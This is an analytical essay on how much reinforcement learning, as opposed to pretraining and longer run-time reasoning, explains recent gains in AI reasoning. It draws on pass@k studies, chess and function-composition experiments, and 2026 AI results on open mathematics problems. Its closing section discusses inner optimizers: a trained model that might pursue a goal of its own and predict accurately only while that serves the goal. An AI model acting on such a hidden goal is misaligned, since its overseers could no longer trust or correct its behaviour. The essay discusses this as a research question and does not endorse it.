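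The same arithmetic weakens claims of new abilities. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. A base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has about a 28% chance of failing all 256. Some of the 226 problems that curriculum training "unlocked" were probably ones the base model could already solve occasionally, and the RL stage may only have made those rare solutions common.

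RL on reasoning is subject to the same threshold during training, because it can reinforce only solutions that appear in the rollouts. Researchers can more easily study whether methods learned on easier problems carry over to harder ones when they know all of the model's training data, as in recent experiments on chess and on composing simple functions.

Pass@k also doesn't measure whether a model can select its correct answers. It credits a model for one correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones, as if a perfect judge were always available to find it. That is nearly true in mathematics with a known answer or programming with good tests, but not in medical diagnosis or legal argument, where a model that gives the right answer most of the time is far more useful than one that gives it once in 200. A long chain of thought can also contain several attempts, most of which the model checks and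 rejects before it answers, but a comparison that counts rollouts treats them as one attempt. Counting tokens would be fairer, though it still wouldn't measure how well a model chooses among its attempts.

### Problems that nobody has solved

People could solve most of the tasks in these studies, so even a clear gain in pass@k would not show superhuman reasoning. Pass@k would be informative about that if researchers measured it on open problems whose solutions are easy to check. If the base model found a solution once in a thousand attempts, pretraining would have made the solution reachable, the verifier would have identified it, and RL would have reduced the number of attempts needed. Oh and colleagues think that such problems may be where sharpening does the most harm. They argue that an open scientific question may be solved by an unusual attempt that works only once, so a developer with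 plenty of compute and a good verifier might do better with a large base model than with its finished version. If the RL version solved the problem and the base model did not, even with the same number of tokens, RL would have added a practical gain. Showing that the base model could not produce the solution at all would still take a very large number of failed attempts.

None of these studies ran that test, and their largest models had 35 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues say it remains open whether heavier RL does more than elicit abilities the base model already has. Outsiders can't make the comparison for the strongest closed models because the developers don't release the base versions, but they could make it for DeepSeek, which has released both V3-Base and R1-Zero.

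## What do small experiments with fully known training data show?

When a large model solves a problem after RL that its base model failed, RL may have taught it a new method, or the method may already have been in its pretraining data. Researchers who choose all of the training data can tell these cases apart. They train a model from scratch on a small domain with exact rules, such as a board game or an invented language, and test it after every stage of training. They can then trace an ability to the stage that produced it. The exact rules also let a program check each step of the model's reasoning.

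Teaching an invented task to a small open model takes less compute, but it leaves some doubt about what the model already knew. That doubt matters because the main dispute among these experiments is whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately.

### From human chess games to puzzles

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the chess website Lichess, using up to 52 billion tokens. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a marker for special cases such as check. The models were trained to predict the next token, so they learned which moves people tend to play.

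The game records contain no reasoning, so the researchers generated some for fine-tuning. They had a pretrained model suggest several ways to continue from chess puzzles, in which each turn has one best move. They merged suggestions that began with the same moves into a tree, then wrote out the tree one branch at a time. Fine-tuning taught the models to write such a tree as their chain of thought, using chess moves instead of words, and then to write the puzzle's solution.

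The last training stage was RL on puzzles with GRPO. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. These models learned first from human play and then from results, as language models do, whereas AlphaZero learned from games against itself. The test set was 1,480 other puzzles. The overall scores leave out the hardest of five difficulty levels, which the models rarely solved.

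### How to divide the compute

Small models take little enough compute that researchers can train them many times. For four model sizes between 20 million and 680 million parameters, Shen and colleagues saved copies at different points in pretraining, fine-tuned each copy in the same way and ran RL on it for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. They then compared which split of compute between pretraining and RL gave the best pass@1 for a given total. When the total was small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because RL did little for a weak model. RL's best share grew with total compute, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

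A short formula describes the results on puzzles of middling difficulty:

pass@1 after RL = *f* + *g* × log₁₀(RL compute / 10²⁰ FLOP)

Here *f* is a model's score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, which depends on how well the model predicted human games before RL. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute is *g*, which grows with the amount of pretraining data and, less strongly, with model size. At the highest level of RL compute, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by score after RL (rank correlation 0.99).

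Pretraining thus raises the score at a fixed amount of RL and makes further RL more productive. Cursor's test on three copies of one model had a similar result, but the chess experiments cover dozens of runs. The formula holds only while scores are still rising. On easy puzzles, strong models' gains shrank as they neared the maximum score.

The researchers used the formula to estimate the best split of compute between pretraining and RL for models they had not trained. RL's share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one, so pretraining should still get most of the compute at these budgets. The shares count operations rather than cost. The largest budget in the estimate, 10²¹ FLOP, is about 1/600 of Ege Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek-R1's RL alone, so we can't infer the best split for a leading model from this trend.

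To see whether the pattern holds outside chess, the researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They then ran fine-tuning and RL on 14 copies saved during pretraining. Copies with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and copies that had read more text gained more from each increase in RL compute. The test covered one model size and measured only pass@1, so it supports the formula for accuracy but can't show whether RL widened the range of problems the model could solve.

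### Correct moves that the model rarely chose

In chess, RL raised pass@1 at every model size but clearly raised pass@16 only in the 20-million-parameter model. In larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and using compute for more pretraining could raise it further than using the same compute for RL. Yue and colleagues had found a similar pattern in open language models.

Every chess position has a limited list of legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could measure how RL changed each move's probability. If RL sharpened all choices equally, the new probabilities would equal the old ones raised to some fixed power and rescaled to add up to 1. With a power of 2, for example, two moves at 60% and 40% would go to 69% and 31%. The most likely move would never change. This rule fit the data only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied widely between positions.

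On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it lifted some correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three, which the researchers call tail discovery, but in other positions it strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These were test puzzles, so the extra confidence in wrong moves must come from training on other puzzles, perhaps from patterns that work on most of them. Together, these gains and losses help explain why pass@16 barely changed.

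A model may still find a move to which it gives less than 5% probability. In a position with 20 legal moves, choosing at random gives each move 5%. A move at 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. So tail discovery shows that RL can overturn a model's preferences, but by the pass@k standard, the model could already find many of these moves. Puzzles that need several such moves in a row are a stronger test, since a model that gives each of three moves 4% would play all three about once in 16,000 attempts.

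After RL, the models also considered more alternatives at each point in their written trees, proposed better moves for both sides, and more often chose the best move they had considered. They did not look further ahead, and they still had trouble finding continuations of more than five moves. Considering more alternatives can produce a correct answer that was already one or two steps away, but many open problems require long chains in which each step depends on the last.

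### Can RL combine skills that a model learned separately?

If RL can combine separately learned skills into new ones, a model could solve problems whose full solutions nobody had written down, whereas human text limits what RL can reach if it only strengthens complete solutions that pretraining made likely. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL can combine skills in this way. They first taught a model individual functions that transform strings of text, such as *f* and *g*, without showing it combinations such as *f*(*g*(*x*)). The model then learned to combine the functions through RL.

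Yuan and colleagues also report that the ability carried over to another task, where the model could combine skills without any RL on that task's combined problems, as long as it had already learned the individual skills. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. The Hugging Face page for *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* lists RL problems at Levels 1 and 2 and test problems at Level 8. If the level is the number of nested functions, the test problems were nested much more deeply than the RL problems.

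Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got the opposite result in *Select and Improve*. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter open model on arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers disguised by random labels. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They then ran RL on chains of three to five such problems, where each answer fed into the next. RL improved the model substantially on these chains if the fine-tuning data had included two-part chains. If the data had included only single problems, RL brought no improvement, though the model could solve the individual parts.

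Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, ran a stricter test with 45-million-parameter models trained from scratch. The models learned two operations on five-character strings. One replaced each character according to a fixed table, and the other moved the first character to the end. In pretraining, the models saw problems that applied the same operation twice, but no mixed problems, which used both operations. They scored 0% on mixed problems both before and after GRPO, even when GRPO trained them on mixed problems. When 2.5% of the pretraining examples were mixed, the models scored 75% before any RL, and GRPO added up to 10 points.

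Ni and colleagues also prove a limit on RL that penalizes a model for drifting from its base version. Let *Q* be the base model's chance of a correct answer and β the strength of the penalty. The best model that this training could produce would answer correctly with probability

*Qa* / (1 − *Q* + *Qa*), where *a* = e^(1/β)

If *Q* is zero, the result is zero. But as Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge, a language model almost never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. With their value of β = 0.05, *a* is about 485 million, so a model that started with one correct answer in a million could in theory reach 99.8% accuracy. In practice, such a model would almost never produce a correct rollout for training to reinforce.

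### How rare a success can be

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether such rare successes explain the dispute. She separately taught three small open models two operations on five-digit strings, one that moved the first digit to the end and one that added 3 to it. She then gave some copies of the models 100 or 300 worked examples that mixed the two operations. Every copy then went through the same 150 steps of GRPO on mixed problems, with a reward only if every intermediate string was correct. The table gives pass@1 on new mixed problems before and after RL.

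| Examples of mixed problems before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

All three models could carry out each operation almost perfectly on its own. Gemma learned to combine them without any mixed examples, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but the two Qwen models failed to, as in the experiments that found no gain. Qu looked into the difference afterwards and found that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, or about one success in 21,000 attempts if it solved each of the six only once. It had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, so a model can score zero on a test of an ability that RL is about to make common.

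This suggests that the disagreement comes mainly from how often each model succeeded by chance before RL. Ni and colleagues' models had seen only their training strings, which gave them no examples of mixing the operations. Yuan and colleagues' model, like Gemma, had probably seen many nested functions in ordinary text and code. The length of the practice problems also matters. Suppose a model correctly passes the answer of one part to the next 5% of the time. A two-part chain has one such handover, so the model would complete it in 5% of attempts, often enough for some groups of rollouts to contain a success. A four-part chain has three handovers, so the model would complete it about once in 8,000 attempts, and nearly every group would contain no success to learn from. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RL with chains of three to five parts, on which a model without two-part examples had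 little chance of success.

Models also need RL on problems that combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, RL on individual skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed on problems that needed two of the skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same on tasks such as inserting and deleting items in a list. RL on single operations barely improved accuracy on long sequences, while RL on sequences improved accuracy on both. This is partly because errors accumulate. A model that gets each operation right 98% of the time completes 30 in a row only about 55% of the time. Sequences also produce intermediate states that rarely come up in training on single operations.

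Neither result contradicts Yuan and colleagues if their RL included two-function problems, as the names of their data sets suggest. But their claim that next-token training failed to teach the skill needs qualifying. Qu's models learned to combine operations from a few hundred worked examples, before any RL. In He and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned on worked solutions did well on problems of the trained length but failed on much longer ones, where models trained with RL did better. So next-token training can teach a combination directly, but RL seems better at extending it beyond the examples.

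### Learning when to use a skill

Some of what looks like a new ability is better judgment about which known method fits a problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of their model on solutions that worked forward from the starting number and another on a mixture of forward and backward solutions. Forward reasoning suits problems that ask for the result, and backward reasoning suits those that ask for the starting number. On longer problems, RL raised the forward-only copy's accuracy from 10.7% to 11.0% on the kind that needed backward reasoning, and the copy never discovered that method. The mixed copy, which had chosen between methods at random, improved from 47.0% to 95.7% on both kinds together, mostly because it learned which method to use for each problem.

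Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found a similar result with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They ran RL on puzzles with three or four numbers but removed every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or an extension of it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to solve such puzzles. The base model could write expressions of this form, but very rarely did so for puzzles that called for them, even with 512 times the training budget. RL on other puzzles had taught it when to use them.

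The models also solved larger puzzles than they had trained on. Given 32 attempts each, they solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number ones. They did worst on solutions such as A/(B − C/D), where the model has to write "A divided by" before working out the difficult part. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were right 61% of the time when they divided one number by a combination of three others, compared with 88% when they divided one pair by another. A fine-tuned model learned the forms in a different order, so Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty to RL rather than to the puzzles. Like the chess models, these seem to gain more from trying alternatives than from planning ahead.

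### Shortcuts that were absent from the training data

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, object that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, whose training text may already have contained similar combinations. To rule this out, they trained a model from scratch on an invented grammar with rules for expanding each of 20 letters into a longer string, such as b into dff. During pretraining, the model saw chains of single steps that expanded a letter or contracted a string back into one. During RL, it received a long string and had to contract it to a particular letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, a solution that used one rule at a time would exceed that limit.

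On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after RL it solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several contractions into one step. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, it replaced bae directly with a. These shortcuts became more frequent after about 5,000 steps of RL and more common than single-rule steps at about 12,500. By the end, the model had used most of its merged steps earlier in training. A short RL run would have missed this change, which may explain some of the disagreement among studies that stopped after a few hundred steps.

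The reward checked the format and the last letter, but not whether each step followed the rules, so the model could earn it with false steps. RL kept false steps rare. A version that learned only by copying its own successful attempts produced many more, because a lucky success can contain a false step and copying reinforces the whole attempt. GRPO, the RL algorithm, also lowers the probability of steps that appear more often in failures than in successes on the same problem. The copying version improved faster at first, then levelled off.

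This is the clearest case in which RL produced a method that the training data lacked. But part of the reason the pretrained model could not solve the harder problems was the 256-token limit. With enough tokens, it might have reached the same letter by applying one rule at a time. The new method is more efficient, but that alone does not make its inferences superhuman.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, using logic circuits that the model had to simplify. Within 16 attempts, the RL model solved between 4 and 27 of the 40 circuits at each of four levels where single steps would not fit. The model it started from rarely solved any, even in 1,024 attempts. The RL model also learned a shortcut that no example had shown and no training problem had required. It replaced "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, since Y exclusive-or Y is always false,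 and applied this shortcut correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

### What human-written text has to supply

RL seems to need only a small amount of combined reasoning in human text to get started. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, 2.5% of the pretraining data was enough, and in Qu's, a few hundred examples were. How the text arranges the steps matters more than how often they appear. In the invented grammar, Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two pretraining sets with about the same share of contractions. RL later found far more shortcuts when the contractions tended to follow one another than when they were more scattered. If the same holds for natural language, a worked derivation helps a reasoning model more than the same facts in separate places.

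People write many such derivations, so a large base model probably succeeds occasionally on most combinations of familiar steps. RL can then make a combination reliable even if nobody has written it, which supports part of the ceiling claim. But a conclusion that needs many unfamiliar combinations in a row may never appear in the rollouts.

People could have reached every conclusion these experiments tested. The puzzles came with solutions, and the invented tasks were simple for anyone who knew the rules. The chess models solved puzzles rather than playing against people, so their results don't show whether titotal was right to predict that a model trained on human games would play like a human.

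The failures may also be weak evidence about large models. Qu ran only 150 steps of RL, far fewer than DeepSeek ran for R1-Zero, and the difference between Gemma and the Qwen models shows how much can depend on a few lucky attempts. A larger model that has read more worked reasoning should make more lucky attempts. But experiments on small models may also overstate what RL adds. In chess, pass@16 rose clearly during RL only in the smallest of the four models, and the larger ones had already gained most of their range from human games.

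## When models outperform expert humans, which part of training deserves the credit?

The small experiments used only problems that people could already solve. In 2026, AI systems began to settle problems that had been open for decades. These systems would be a natural test of the claim that RL accounts for most of the recent gain in reasoning. But their developers have published little about their training, and the cleaner comparisons involve models that are a year or two older.

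### Problems that nobody had solved

Tests with known answers no longer show much difference between the strongest models and experts. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of research-level mathematics problems. People had already solved those problems, so solving open problems is better evidence that a model can reason beyond what people have written.

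In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ, which the mathematician Will Sawin later put at 0.014. OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion to it.

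In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down in finite time. It also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But Lean guarantees only the statement written in it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the accompanying paper contain different arguments, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution.

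OpenAI followed this in October with 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and repaired 14 others. By late November, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but also expected some serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

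Two later results have been checked more closely. In late October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven. Five outside physicists confirmed the result in November, after checking that the Lean code stated the right problem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. Independent mathematicians verified the 17-million-line proof with several proof checkers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

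If these proofs are correct, they go beyond anything people had written. Superhuman inference, as defined earlier, also requires that the people who wrote the training text could not have reached the conclusion. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has written a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he says it still has many problems. People with enough time may have been able to reach some of these conclusions.

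People also contributed directly. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a letter in which Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right analogous situation. He says Claude then far outpaced him and supplied steps that amazed him. The Erdős proof and most of the October manuscripts are therefore clearer evidence of what a model can do without an expert's help.

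### Everything changed at once

Pretraining, RL, longer reasoning at run time, and scaffolding could each explain part of these results. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools or work alongside copies of itself, and the Navier–Stokes effort used a great deal of it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. They reached the proof after 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens.

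OpenAI's staff also steered the work. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem, some to prove and some to disprove. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the other groups.

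The October manuscripts took far fewer tokens than the Navier–Stokes proof. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent, working from a single prompt, produced almost all of them. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens per result, so the Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many. Infobae reports that the same model produced both. If so, training stayed about the same while the scaffolding changed, and the comparison suggests that large groups of agents aren't necessary for most open problems this model can solve. They may have been necessary for Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI has published no single-agent attempt at it.

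Running more attempts is another possible explanation, since a counterexample found by trying many candidates is as good as one found by insight. But only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, and most of the rest prove a general statement. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model can search for proofs too.

The timing of the training points to RL. OpenAI says it had been training the new model since August 28 and had seen a "step change in performance" by September 1. Four days is far too short to pretrain a leading model, so OpenAI almost certainly started from one it had already pretrained. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted a large RL run, which it had paused for safety reasons, also on August 28, but doesn't say that this was the new model's training run.

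Even if they are, the RL run may not account for all of the improvement over Astra. The model may have had a better base than Astra's, and some of its RL may have happened before the pause. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August and "previously paused" in September, so outsiders can't tell whether it had already begun. OpenAI also replaced its agents with a further-trained version during the Navier–Stokes effort.

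Astra's gains are also hard to attribute to one part of training. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs, but that figure doesn't separate pretraining from RL. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of Astra had already made progress on ten long-open problems using tokens worth about $2,000 in total. Large amounts of run-time compute therefore can't explain those results, but a larger base model and more RL remain equally plausible explanations.

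Human ideas may also have entered the training. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, used OpenAI's products while working on related fluid problems. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from their usage helped improve its models.

### More RL on the same base

The best way to isolate RL is to compare models with the same pretraining. Ord does this with Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that he thinks Anthropic probably built from 3.6. He plots their scores on an AIME benchmark against the number of tokens they used. At Sonnet 3.6's normal answer length, 3.7 would score only slightly higher. Most of 3.7's advantage comes from its ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long.

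The comparison depends on the two models sharing a base, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. It also starts from a model that had already been through ordinary post-training, so it measures what the move to long reasoning added rather than the whole effect of RL.

If Kourabi and Patel are right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series share GPT-4o's base, then RL and longer reasoning produced nearly all of OpenAI's gains over about 18 months. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that they share a base, and models that do can still differ in their training before RL. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI feeds data from its post-training projects back into mid-training, a round of training between pretraining and RL. They also say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining runs.

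On OpenAI's charts, o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and GPT-5 matches o3's with about a third of o3's tokens. Since o3 had about ten times the RL compute of o1, Ord concludes that ten times as much RL compute is worth about three times as much run-time reasoning. The comparison of o1 and o3 supports this directly. The GPT-5 comparison adds less, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL compute GPT-5 used, and Ord assumes another tenfold increase because it would fit the pattern.

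### GPT-4.5 and the o-series

OpenAI ran something close to the opposite experiment with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. The company had pretrained GPT-4.5 with much more compute than GPT-4o but hadn't trained it to reason at length. OpenAI's launch figures compare it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at its highest effort:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
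| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

More pretraining improved the score on every row, and it nearly quadrupled the AIME score without any long chain of thought. o3-mini's AIME score was more than double that, but it did worse than both other models on the freelance jobs. This fits Ord's suggestion that RL teaches a narrow range of tasks in depth and pretraining teaches a wide range. o3-mini may also have done worse on the freelance jobs because a small model stores less knowledge.

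These figures don't separate the effect of pretraining from that of RL, because o3-mini also reasoned for much longer before it answered. OpenAI's launch figures don't include GPT-4.5's base model trained with the same RL as the o-series. In the chess experiments, a model with more pretraining gained more from each increase in RL compute, so combining GPT-4.5's base with that RL would probably have produced a better model than either GPT-4.5 or o3-mini.

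The subjects in which models now surpass experts could also help separate the causes. After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the proof should generalize to "anything you can definitely test". If RL supplied most of the gain, we would expect models to pull ahead in mathematics and code, where programs can check results, and to lag elsewhere. Understanding AI also raises the possibility of a model that solves the hardest mathematics problems but struggles to plan a wedding. But mathematics is also where outsiders can most easily prove that a model has beaten the experts. A model might make superhuman judgments about history or policy that no one could confirm.

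### Ten thousand times more RL or a hundred times more reasoning

Ord's estimate that RL compute must rise 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold rise in run-time reasoning comes mainly from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. They show the model's AIME accuracy rising as OpenAI increased either RL compute or reasoning length by a factor of 100:

run-time reasoning: about 20% → 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase

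RL compute: about 33% → 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase

RL's line is about half as steep as the run-time line. If it were exactly half as steep, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. At the graph's 16.5 points per tenfold increase, it would take roughly 4,300 times as much. A later OpenAI graph that includes o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. The two slopes are fairly close, but both graphs come from OpenAI and cover one kind of mathematics test. The run-time slope has wider support because Ord finds about the same slope for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the AIME and for many OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

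Ord connects RL's shallow slope with the small amount of information in each reward, but a better explanation is that rollouts get longer during training, as R1-Zero's did. If RL were just 10,000 times less efficient at every scale, its line would move to the right and stay just as steep. But if rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. This effect alone could halve the slope.

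The shallow slope mattered little while RL was cheap. In Ord's example, raising RL compute tenfold increases total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 from cheap increases in RL. In the paper version a month later, he allowed for "another jump or two".

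Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data is too limited for strong conclusions, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 graphs, there were few data points, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders don't know. The first objection has an answer, since Ord's paper reproduces a later version of the graphs in which OpenAI included the relative numbers. They confirm that both graphs cover a factor of about 100.

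Epoch AI also thinks RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3, when it took such a tiny part of the budget that OpenAI had little reason to economize on it. It cites a study of smaller training runs in which a better RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If a developer doubled the slope of o1's line in the same way, a tenfold increase in RL compute would add 33 points, about as much as a tenfold increase in reasoning length. The 10,000-fold figure therefore reflects how OpenAI trained in 2024 and early 2025, and may be far too high for 2026.

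Later models also need fewer tokens for the same result. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. This doesn't show that RL was responsible, since OpenAI may also have improved pretraining or trained the model on a stronger model's reasoning. Epoch AI also notes that models are getting much better at problems they must answer without writing any reasoning, and that RL doesn't seem to be driving this. If so, pretraining has kept improving reasoning ability while RL received most of the attention.

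### Causes that multiply

Ord and Epoch AI agree that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. Epoch AI adds that RL lets models do some tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of run-time compute, in large part because those tasks need many steps. The benefits of RL and run-time compute therefore depend on each other, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from each.

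Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of problems, RL doubles that share, and long reasoning triples it:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Without RL | 5% | 15% |
| With RL | 10% | 30% |

RL and long reasoning together add 25 points. If we count RL first, it adds 5 points and long reasoning adds 20. If we count long reasoning first, it adds 10 points and RL adds 15. RL's share of the gain is therefore 20% or 60%, depending only on which we count first.

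Logarithms remove the problem in this example. RL multiplies the score by 2 and the total multiplies it by 6, so RL's share is log 2 / log 6, or about 39%, whichever cause we count first. But this works only because each cause multiplies the score by the same amount with or without the other. Suppose instead that long reasoning does nothing for a model without RL, so that the 15% in the table becomes 5%. Then RL adds 5 points if we count it first and all 25 if we count it last. Removing RL would lower the score by 25 points and removing long reasoning would lower it by 20, so the two losses add up to 45 points, although the total gain is only 25.

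Real models probably fall between these cases. Base models benefit from more computation when they can make hundreds of attempts and a verifier picks the correct one, as the pass@k experiments showed. They seem to get much less from one long chain of thought, because they haven't learned to check their work and change course. We can't measure the difference from Ord's chart, which has no score for Sonnet 3.6 at 30 times its usual length. Pretraining also increases the gain, since RL does little for a weak base model.

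RL can deserve much of the credit for past gains even if scaling it further is a poor investment. Without RL, OpenAI's models from o1 to GPT-5 would probably have lost most of their gain in reasoning over GPT-4o, because they couldn't have used long chains of thought well. A developer deciding what to pay for next would instead ask what a further tenfold increase in RL compute would add, which on Ord's figures is about as much as tripling run-time reasoning.

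OpenAI could answer the question for its 2026 systems by running the pretrained base, a copy from partway through RL and the finished model on the roughly 4,000 problems it has already used, each with the same range of token budgets. The problems that the finished model failed to solve would matter too, and Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish them. So far OpenAI has released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, according to Leech and colleagues.

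## What happens to the arguments about inner optimizers when training rewards results?

Developers almost certainly used rewards for correct results to train the models that settled open problems in 2026. But much of the worry about inner optimizers, which are trained models that search for ways to meet objectives of their own, concerns models trained only to predict text.

### How a pure predictor might become an optimizer

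The argument that prediction alone could produce a dangerous inner optimizer has four premises:

1. People pursue goals, and their goals shape what they write, so predicting their text well requires modeling how they search for ways to reach those goals.
2. Training produces a network that can carry out such a search.
3. The search comes to serve a goal of the network's own, whoever's text the network is predicting.
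4. That goal differs from accurate prediction, and it survives further training.

If all four are true, the model predicts accurately only for as long as accurate prediction serves its other goal.

The claim about modeling people has the most support. A network that predicts a strong chess player's moves needs some way to find strong moves, and it may need to be better at this than the player if Yudkowsky is right that a text can be harder to predict than to write. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that predicting human behavior might require a process similar to human judgment, including its motives. They added that a system that can reason about other people's optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself.

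The inference from modeling a search to having a goal is much weaker. A network predicting a chess game may search for good moves, but winning is the player's goal, and those moves don't help the network predict the next document if it is a recipe.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which introduced the term mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues say that they focus largely on reinforcement learning. Their main examples are cleaning robots and agents in mazes, and modeling people is only one of several conditions that they think make inner optimizers more likely. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger calls misalignment from RL on long tasks the "most traditional" of the threats he worries about, and traces it to the 2019 paper.

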